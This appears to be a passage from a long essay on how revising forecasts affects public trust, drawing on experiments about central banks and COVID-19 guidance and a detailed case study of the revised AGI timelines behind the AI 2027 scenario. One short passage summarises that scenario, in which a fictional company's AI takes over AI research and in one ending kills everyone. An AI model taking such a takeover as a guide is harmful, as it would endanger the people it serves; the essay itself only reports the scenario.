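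In *Building Central Bank Credibility*, McMahon and Rholes (2024) tested the opposite case, where a central bank's forecasts are inaccurate but consistent. They showed thousands of Americans three years of the bank's quarterly inflation forecasts alongside actual inflation. Participants forecast inflation for the next quarter, saw the bank's forecast, and could then change theirs. The researchers measured the bank's credibility by how far participants moved towards its forecast. Someone who starts at 4%, sees the bank forecast 2% and moves to 3% has gone halfway, which is the correct response if the bank's forecasts and their own are equally precise.

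People followed accurate banks more closely than inaccurate ones, though the difference was smaller than it should have been. They also gave recent errors too much weight. Some banks had made their large errors early in the three years and others late, but their average error was the same. A recent decline in accuracy reduced a bank's credibility more than a recent improvement raised it. No bank revised a forecast for the same quarter, so the results don't show how a revision affects trust. They do suggest that keeping an outdated forecast to look consistent is risky, because when the forecast fails, the error will be large and recent.

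Explanations helped banks with low credibility, but only partly. People moved closer to the bank's forecast when it came with a text that supported the outlook. Adding that the bank had forecast better than similar institutions helped further, while saying it had done worse removed the gain. It made no difference whether the bank blamed its errors on unforeseeable shocks or admitted its own policy mistakes.

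### Reversals during the pandemic

Large audiences saw COVID-19 projections and advice change, often within weeks. In May and June 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how people respond to uncertain projections. According to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), messages that emphasised the most alarming projections without mentioning the uncertainty increased support for using models to guide policy by 21%. Most of the increase came from people with less scientific knowledge.

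That gain may not last. Kreps and Kriner found that reversed projections may shrink the benefit of downplaying uncertainty, or even reduce trust in science. Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study* reports that they recommended acknowledging uncertainty, even though this may reduce trust somewhat at first. A reversed projection has changed and also looks wrong compared with the new one, so this finding doesn't show which of the two caused any loss of trust.

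The effect of political criticism depended on who was criticising. A quotation from Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, disparaging the models led to a 13% drop in support for using them to guide reopening, and support for science also fell. Criticism from Republicans had no effect, apparently because people expected it. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who revises may lose more trust if a usual ally complains than if a regular critic does, though Kreps and Kriner didn't test this for revisions.

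In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) gave 300 people in Canada and the United States four short passages about masks, distancing and how the virus spreads. In one version, officials had first advised against masks and now recommended them, while in the other they had recommended masks months ago and still did. People who read about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness on a 7-point scale. They also rated public health authorities 0.47 lower for expertise. Canadians who read about changes were less willing to download a contact-tracing app (2.41 against 3.16 out of 5), but Americans were not.

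The officials in the consistent version had also been right from the start, while those in the other version had given advice that later evidence contradicted. The difference in ratings therefore combines the effect of changing advice with the effect of having been wrong. Without a neutral version, the experiment also can't show whether change lowered the ratings or consistency raised them.

An earlier experiment had the same problem. In April 2020, researchers showed 1,900 Americans the latest projection of COVID-19 deaths from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and reminded some of them that President Trump had previously played down the threat. Those who were reminded adjusted their own estimates less in response to the projection and trusted the government less. Gretton and colleagues note that these participants may have been reacting to the president's inconsistency or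 to his having been wrong. His record seems to have damaged trust in a projection he did not make.

### Stating uncertainty before the reversal

A source can prepare for a reversal by stating its uncertainty in the first forecast. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 328 British adults in November 2020, before people knew much about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Half read that a government representative had confirmed that a new vaccine was 60% effective and would allow restrictions to end. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

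The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the contrary research, but it fell further among those who had read the confident version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, although the resulting gap in willingness could have been due to chance.

The cautious announcement was wrong too, because 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%. It still reduced trust less, so stating a range may limit the loss of trust even when the result falls outside it. But the two announcements also differed in what they promised about restrictions, and the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the weaker promise led to the smaller loss.

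In *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024), 800 people read that a public health authority had found no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. Depending on the version they read, the authority expressed no uncertainty, expressed uncertainty without giving a reason, or attributed it to either imprecise data or an incomplete count of patients. Participants then learned that new data showed a link. Stating uncertainty reduced the loss of trust, and explaining it didn't seem to do any harm.

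Both experiments varied how certain the source sounded, and the source was wrong in every version. They show that people penalise a wrong source more if it sounded certain, much as the Brier score does, but not how people treat a source that changes a forecast before anyone knows the answer.

Stating uncertainty can also lower trust from the outset. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study in Spain in which uncertain wording about an invented flu outbreak lowered trust in the health ministry, even when the message included a statement that such uncertainty is normal. Vague phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" may cause more distrust than a numerical range.

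In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues predicted that the better evidence fits what people already believe, the more trust a source will lose by calling it uncertain. If they are right, a forecaster's supporters may be the readers who least want a forecast given as a range.

### Warning people that advice may change

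In their second study, Gretton and colleagues tested a general warning that was not tied to a particular forecast. Some of the 1,399 American participants read a 98-word message before reading passages like those in the first study. The message explained that better evidence may replace the best evidence available now, and asked them to imagine being an official whose advice had to change with the evidence. The first two rows below are ratings of public health authorities out of 7, and the third is out of 5.

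| | No warning: advice consistent | No warning: advice changed | Warning: advice consistent | Warning: advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to be vaccinated | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Without the warning, people rated officials lower on expertise and trustworthiness when their advice had changed. With it, these differences disappeared. For expertise, the gap closed mostly because the warning lowered the ratings of consistent officials by 0.29 points. Ratings of officials who had changed their advice rose by only 0.18 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The results for trustworthiness were better. Officials who had changed their advice gained 0.28 points, and the 0.19-point loss for consistent officials could have been due to chance.

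Warning people that advice may change helps a source that later changes its advice, but may hurt one that doesn't. For forecasters who expect to update every few months, a warning seems worthwhile. However, the warning in this study came from researchers, and Gretton and colleagues think people might dismiss the same words as an excuse if they came from the officials who then changed their advice. They suggest having someone else give the warning.

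### One revision read as the first of several

Readers who still trust a source can also misread its revision by expecting further revisions to go the same way, a tendency called the trend effect. Psychologists demonstrated it in five studies with Norwegian students and American volunteers. In two of the studies, participants read an invented expert's forecasts for the year 2100 from two reports, published in 2000 and 2013, and guessed what the expert would say ten years later.

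| Forecast for 2100 | First report | Second report | Average guess at the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm |
| Sea-level rise | 60 cm | 40 cm | 37 cm |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Chance of a given grain harvest | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Chance of a given grain harvest | 70% | 60% | 48% |

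If the expert updates correctly, the best guess at their next probability is their latest one (the martingale property). This doesn't hold for median dates, which tend to move later with each year that passes without the event. Across the five studies, no more than 22% of people in any condition chose the latest probability. Most expected the expert to keep moving in the same direction.

Readers would be right to expect a sluggish forecaster, such as Bob with his recession forecast, to keep revising in the same direction. To test whether this explained participants' expectations, the psychologists told some of them that the forecasts came from a computer model, which has no reputation to protect. About 68% still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% when the forecaster was human. The psychologists suggest that people may confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the world.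 If the sea itself had risen by 20 cm, it would make sense to expect it to rise further.

Readers can be misled if they treat one revision as the start of a trend. In February 2015, the International Research Institute for Climate and Society put the chance of El Niño developing that season at 48%, down from 63% a month earlier. A reader who expected further downgrades might have predicted about 33% for March. Instead, the institute announced in March that El Niño had arrived. One outcome can't show whether 48% was a good forecast, but the reader had no reason to go below it.

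The trend effect also changes how seriously people take a number. In an earlier experiment, participants read that a criminal profiler had revised the estimated probability of a suspect's guilt. They were less convinced of guilt when the estimate had fallen to a given figure than when it had risen to it. In another of the five studies, students compared places with the same moderate landslide risk. About two thirds thought residents would worry more where the risk had risen from low than where it had fallen from high. So when a forecaster goes from 80% to 70%, readers may come away with an impression nearer 60%, without distrusting the forecaster at all.

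The students in the first snow experiment relied mostly on the newer forecast and did not extend the trend. Each extra inch in the Tuesday forecast raised their snowfall estimate by 0.83 inches, and each extra inch in the Monday forecast raised it by 0.11. If they had been extending the trend, a higher Monday forecast would have lowered their estimate. They were predicting snow rather than the next forecast. Unlike readers of long-range forecasts, they also saw the outcome every week, which may have taught them to rely on the newer number.

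### When changed advice does no harm

Changed advice doesn't always reduce trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which a change in the recommended use of antibiotics did not affect the credibility of doctors or medical experts. In another, on whether red meat causes cancer, disagreement between researchers or between findings damaged trust in scientists more than changed guidance from a single source did. When a source revises its own forecast, readers still have one current answer and don't have to choose between competing ones, as they do in a dispute.

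In the cases where trust fell, the source had sounded certain, the change reversed what people should do, or nobody explained why the figures conflicted. Trust fell most consistently when the earlier statement had also turned out to be wrong. A modest change to a forecast that came with a range and a reason should do little to reduce trust if nobody yet knows the outcome. No experiment has tested exactly that combination, which is the usual one for AI timelines.

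It is also unclear what happens to trust when a source revises repeatedly. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly stating uncertainty affects trust over time. The snow experiments come closest, because some of the invented forecast providers changed their forecasts six weeks in a row. Trust fell steadily only in the first experiment, and only among students who met such a provider first. But each week brought a new storm, and the students learned within days whether the change had been right. When a forecaster moves the predicted date of a distant event six times, readers see all six changes before they can learn whether any of them was right.

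## The AI 2027 forecasts and the reaction to each revision

Daniel Kokotajlo published six revised forecasts within twenty months of *AI 2027*. The first three gave later dates, and the next three gave earlier ones. None of them can yet be checked against the outcome, so readers have had to judge each revision without knowing whether the old or new date was more accurate.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project forecast dates for several milestones. A reader who compares the date for one milestone with the date for another can mistake the difference for a revision.

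| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its engineers (the main milestone in 2025) |
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work (the main milestone from January 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
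| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group treats as artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Superintelligence | AI vastly better than humans |

### A year in the title

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI takes over coding and then AI research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within months. In one ending the AI kills everyone by 2030, and in the other people slow its development in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They said their goal was predictive accuracy but acknowledged that they were depicting one of many possible futures.

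The year came from Kokotajlo's forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. In a comment reproduced in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo explained that by then "it was too late to rewrite the whole thing to happen a year later". The team still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, and stated in the first footnote that their medians were somewhat later.

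Lifland, one of the lead forecasters, had a much later median. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), he wrote in June 2025 that his median for AGI was roughly 2032, with a 15–20% chance by 2027, the year in the title.

### What they believed, and when

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, gives both men's median dates for AGI. A dash means the record has no new figure or no stated reason.

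| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | – |
| Nov 2020 | 2030 | – | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland: thought people in AI safety were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 | Lifland: had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests |
| Dec 2022 | 2027 | – | Kokotajlo: had just joined OpenAI |
| Jan 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: can't recall exactly, but probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
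| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | Lifland: can't recall, but partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| Dec 2024 | – | 2032 | Lifland: early results from the timelines model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| Feb 2025 | 2028 | – | Kokotajlo: an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and probably a slowdown in one kind of training |
| Apr 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the finished model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder |
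| July–Aug 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: better models and slightly slower progress. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| Nov 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 | Lifland: the new model, adjusted by his own judgement |

(Kokotajlo gave his reason for the August change in a post that FutureSearch quotes.)

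Lifland inferred the medians in the early rows from the chance Kokotajlo had given to human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Part of the twenty-year jump during 2020 may therefore come from the different methods and definitions rather than a change in Kokotajlo's view.

Even so, the largest changes came before *AI 2027* made either man well known, and nearly all of them were towards earlier dates. Lifland moved his median 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, and had pushed it back by about three and a half years by January 2026. Readers who first heard of the two forecasters in 2025 saw only the changes towards later dates.

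Lifland is unusually frank about why he changed his forecast in 2024. He moved it earlier by three years, partly because of the people he was spending time with, which is weak evidence about AI unless they knew something he didn't. He may have been right to defer to them, but he can't now check whether he deferred too much, because he no longer remembers why he made the change.

When a milestone doesn't arrive, a good forecaster should expect their median date for it to move somewhat later, since medians don't obey the martingale property. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was a little over three years away in April 2025 and almost five years away nine months later. That shift was too large for the passing of time alone to justify, and he gave other reasons for it.

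### titotal's critique and what it changed

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model that accompanied the scenario. The model started from the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, which were those that take a person about 15 minutes. One version assumed that this length would first double in four and a half months and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

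Those assumptions have a consequence that is easy to miss. The time needed for every doubling there could ever be is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 45 months, whatever length it starts from, even if AI in 2025 could manage only tasks lasting a billionth of a second. The date therefore depends on just two figures, the first doubling time and the 10%. The original model allowed for a range of doubling times but treated the 10% as certain, and titotal thought the arguments for it were thin.

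titotal also found that a widely shared graph, which the team had presented as their forecast, didn't come from the model. In another part of the work, the team had fitted a curve to test scores and then used a date of their own choosing in the simulation. titotal at first accused them of leaving this date out of the write-up, then found it in a table there and apologised.

In December 2025, the team rejected most of the criticisms in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, but admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors". Fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in one version of the model, using Lifland's assumptions.

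That 27-month change was in the model's output, not in Lifland's own forecast. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he already gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He cited both the corrections and the evidence about programmers, so the critique accounts for some unknown part of those two years.

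This revision does count against the earlier forecast, since a more careful check would have caught the errors before publication. The team reduced the damage by answering titotal, offering a $500 reward and publishing the effect of the fixes on the forecast date. In a reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader accepted the technical findings but thought titotal was too confident about the philosophical conclusions. A flawed model can still be better than an unstated hunch, but few readers would have realised that one of the model's most important guesses was treated as certain.

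### "Officially been postponed"

In August 2025, Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved later, to 2029. In October, FutureSearch, which had contributed its own forecasts to the project, reviewed how everyone's forecasts had changed. It had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the others expected. It called the others' later dates "(light) evidence" for its own view, but said that if AI transformed the world in 2029 or 2032, the others' forecasts would still have been closer than its own.

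In November, Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". This was half a year later than his August figure, based on how the AI Futures Project converts such phrases into dates. Marcus announced in a post headed "BREAKING" that the scenario "has officially been postponed". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled. The group had won attention in Washington, and the Irish Examiner noted that Vice-President JD Vance had appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview.

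Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Marcus overstated their agreement, because a median of around 2030 puts the chance of that close to 50%. His other objection, that events would almost certainly not unfold exactly as described, is true of any detailed story about the future, and the team had said much the same. Marcus also made a stronger forecast of his own, writing that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

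Coverage in trade publications was calmer. Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here's Why* quoted the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, who thought the change merely showed how uncertain everyone was. It also reported that the team's median had moved back roughly three years. Since publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years and Lifland's by about four.

The coverage grew in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner carried the Guardian's article, which began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity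 in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc, began by saying that he had predicted the world would end in April 2027. He had not predicted this, and humanity survives until 2030 even in the story's darker ending.

The Guardian's article was more careful than its opening suggests. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected later dates, but it still compared 2027 with the new model's dates.

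### How 2027 became 2034

Several outlets reported that Kokotajlo had moved superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. In its clarification, the AI Futures Project listed the mistakes behind such reports:

- Some articles implied that the team had been confident that AI would reach a major milestone in 2027.
- Some compared the old mode with a new median, or with the date the new model gave when every assumption was set to its median.
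- Some treated the dates shown by default on the group's website as Kokotajlo's, although they used Lifland's assumptions.

Setting every assumption to its median can give a different date from the forecaster's median. Suppose a bridge needs two stages of work, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, and these add up to two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median for the whole job is six years.

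The mistakes about dates all made the change look larger. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, while the headlines implied a shift of seven years. The 2034 date seems to have come from the website's default settings, which were based on Lifland's assumptions.

The group is partly to blame, and admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions after the articles appeared, but the wrong comparison was already circulating and continued to spread. In October, Voss (2026) repeated in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2027 to 2034. That was wrong in January, and by October Kokotajlo had also moved his dates earlier twice.

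### The critics' best point

The critics' strongest objection was to the title. Readers reasonably take a year on the cover of a forecast as the date being forecast. Most never read the footnotes, and the prominent note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year did not appear until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In an online discussion of the title, Kokotajlo recalled that others had persuaded him to keep it short and include "27". If a year in the title helps a forecast reach a large audience, the forecasters should expect that audience to remember the year.

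The team could have put Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians beside the title from the first day. The usual defence, that a concrete story needs dates, justifies the dates inside the story but not the omission of the medians. A later year would have needed the same label, since *AI 2029* would have encouraged readers to treat 2029 as a promise.

The title explains why a reader might think Kokotajlo had been sure of 2027, but it doesn't excuse attributing Lifland's figures to him.

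### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They judged that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the others were on schedule.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The length of coding tasks AI could manage was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph. Readers who had checked progress against the graph would therefore have thought AI was far behind on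 this measure when it was roughly on schedule.

The scenario puts the takeover of AI research between January and December 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 to 51 months and happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 once it included this slowdown.

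The AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves by a less flattering method than they could have. Averaging over individual predictions instead of over categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought that was a worse guide. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%, and by August they put the pace at 70–90%. The grades cover only the early part of the scenario, so they can't show whether AI will speed up its own development as the scenario supposes, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

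### The dates move back towards 2027

The forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. Readers who had taken the previous shift to later dates as a trend would have expected the dates to keep moving later.

| Published | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Top-expert-dominating AI: December 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2035 (Lifland) |
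| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI: about 1.5 years earlier for both |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher: even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November | – | – | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all authors). Top-expert-dominating AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues added the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They cited faster progress in coding than they had expected. They also gave a little weight to the researchers at AI companies who still predicted that their own work would be automated early. These researchers may have an interest in predicting this, but the team reasoned that if none of them had thought automation possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

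The August change was small, but the forecast ranges remained wide. Lifland and colleagues gave 80% ranges for when an automated coder would arrive: January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. They also stated that the forecasts assumed companies would move as fast as technically feasible.

Their simplest method shows how sensitive such dates are to a single estimate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to twenty times as fast. Subtracting the original speed from each figure, the extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. If it doubles every five months, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of staff at Anthropic pointed to a doubling time of about three and a half months, which is six weeks shorter and would bring the date forward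 by half a year, to late 2027.

The November forecast followed a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. AI's share of the extra 0.9 is therefore about 0.7, which gives the speed-up of 1.7 that surprised the forecasters. In the group's reconstruction of *AI 2027*, progress doesn't reach that speed until about April 2027, five months later.

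Each step is uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the same calculation would give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.5. The public can check the trend in test scores, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. The 80% is therefore based mainly on METR's judgement of material that outsiders can't see.

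Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They concluded that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and titled their paper "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their probabilities for AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so some of them thought it more likely not to happen by then. They had already seen the effect of putting a year in the title of AI 2027, but they used the same year in this title, again without the probabilities.

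### How people received the earlier dates

Much of the November coverage was alarmed. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, called for people to "pull the emergency brakes" and quoted the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought METR's findings naively pointed to even earlier dates than the *AI 2027* team had given. In Defense One, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, put an admission of error in the headline and followed it with the news that superintelligence could arrive within a year. The admission made the warning more striking, whereas in January headline writers had used a change of mind as a reason to worry less and to doubt the forecaster.

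The Chinese headline can be translated as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", which is close to calling him a flip-flopper. But the article defined the milestone, gave the range of dates from the different methods and explained which figures the public could check.

The main objections concerned the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that "people are updating too quickly". METR had measured progress towards automating AI research, but people who expect AGI much later often think the hard part is going from automated AI research to expertise in every other field. Data from those fields may be slow to collect, and METR's report doesn't cover this. This is a strong objection to the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI, but it barely affects the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli had revised too, having largely endorsed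 METR's findings in an earlier article.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates were "directionally correct" but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many were making a change they should have made months earlier, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration all along. If he is right, some of the November shift was a late response to evidence that was already available.

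### Direction, size or prior view

In November 2025, critics attacked the old forecast and treated the revision as an admission of error. In November 2026, critics mostly attacked the new forecast, asking whether the evidence justified it. Few seem to have argued that the group should lose its standing because its dates had moved later and then earlier again.

The actual size of the changes doesn't explain this. Marcus reacted to a forecast that had changed by two years since publication, or by half a year since August. In April 2026 both forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, and six months later Voss was still reporting the January story. Kokotajlo's even-odds date for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from the end of 2028 into 2027, roughly a year earlier. The apparent size may have mattered more, because a delay from 2027 to 2034 would have been large.

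Direction is a better candidate for explaining the difference in reaction, since a later date seems to permit delay and an earlier one seems to call for action. But the revisions also differed in other ways. The later dates moved away from the year everyone remembered, while the November dates moved back towards it, which could make the original forecast look right all along. METR's report also gave the more recent revision a visible outside cause. In experiments, observers thought better of people who changed their minds because of good evidence, but Kokotajlo's explanation in November 2025 was a short post saying that things were going somewhat slower. In 2026 several other prominent people changed their forecasts in the same weeks, which made it harder to single him out.

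People's prior views partly predict which side they took. Marcus had dismissed the scenario from the start and welcomed the delay, while Mowshowitz, who has long taken early dates seriously, defended the team both times. But prior views don't determine how strongly people react. FutureSearch had also expected much later dates and had as much reason as Marcus to claim victory, but it claimed only light evidence for its view. Mowshowitz approved of the direction of the change in November 2026 but still thought the forecast was too high.

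A single group's record can't separate these explanations. The six revisions came from the same people, each followed from the last, and different outlets covered them. The best-known articles are also the most likely to be extreme. A proper test would show randomly chosen readers the same forecaster, the same reason and a change of the same size, and vary only whether the new date was earlier or later.

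The case can still count against some sweeping claims. Revising a forecast doesn't always ruin a forecaster's standing, since journalists reported the group's November 2026 forecast as important news ten months after mocking the previous one. A detailed public record doesn't always prevent misreporting, since the group had published its figures and Voss still got them wrong. Explaining a change didn't protect the group from ridicule either, although the ridicule might have been worse without the explanation.

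Better evidence may come soon. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the group will have to move its dates later again. This time the reason would be obvious to everyone, and the group would be moving away from a year it had called likely, not just more likely than any other single year.

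## Other changes of mind about AI, and people who keep no record

The AI Futures Project published its dates, definitions and reasons, so readers can work out how much each forecast changed. Most people who change their minds about AI leave a less complete record. Some give a number one year and a phrase the next, and others have never given a number.

### Dwarkesh Patel moves to 2030

Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which he interviews and argues with AI researchers. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

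Some of Patel's evidence came from AI companies. OpenAI had reported that daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest AI users among its researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer, though this measures how much researchers use AI, not what they gain from it. He attributed much of his change of mind to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI will improve at AI research in the same way, because researchers can often test automatically whether a new training method works.

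It is hard to tell how far he moved his date. "The better part of a decade" means more than five years, so his old date was 2031 at the earliest, and "at least" allows a much later one. A new date of 2030 would be a modest revision from 2032 but a drastic one from 2045. According to the Limitless Podcast, he suggested in July 2025 that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, but that doesn't help much because AGI may be an easier milestone than superintelligence.

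The objections he answered later that month mostly concerned his argument. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), one reader who uses AI all day at work, and sees nothing like what Patel describes, asks whether he has "a real job" doing the same. Another, Cindy Wu, objects that someone first has to decide what to measure, and turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But he chose which objections to discuss, so he may have left out readers who simply mocked him for changing his mind.

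Mowshowitz, who had expected fast progress for longer, wrote of the November revisions in general that "past predictive failures are not what is important". That is generous to newcomers but goes too far, because if someone's last forecast was badly wrong, readers need to know why before deciding how much to trust the next one.

### Benjamin Todd grades himself

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. In March 2025, he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he recalls that many people accused him of falling for company bosses' hype. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked what he had written. He judged about three of the article's informal predictions to be on track and three or four too slow. He also graded numerical forecasts that he had made for an expert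 panel in August 2025:

| Question | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April |
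| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion in July for OpenAI and Anthropic together |

Todd counted the two test scores as misses and said the other three results were within his stated ranges. The task-length and revenue results were provisional, since the year had not ended. All five questions depend on how fast AI improves, so two misses in the same direction may reflect one mistake.

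Todd did worse on another forecast. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize calibre by December 2027, and AI solved one fifteen months before that deadline. His Brier score for this forecast is 0.86, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

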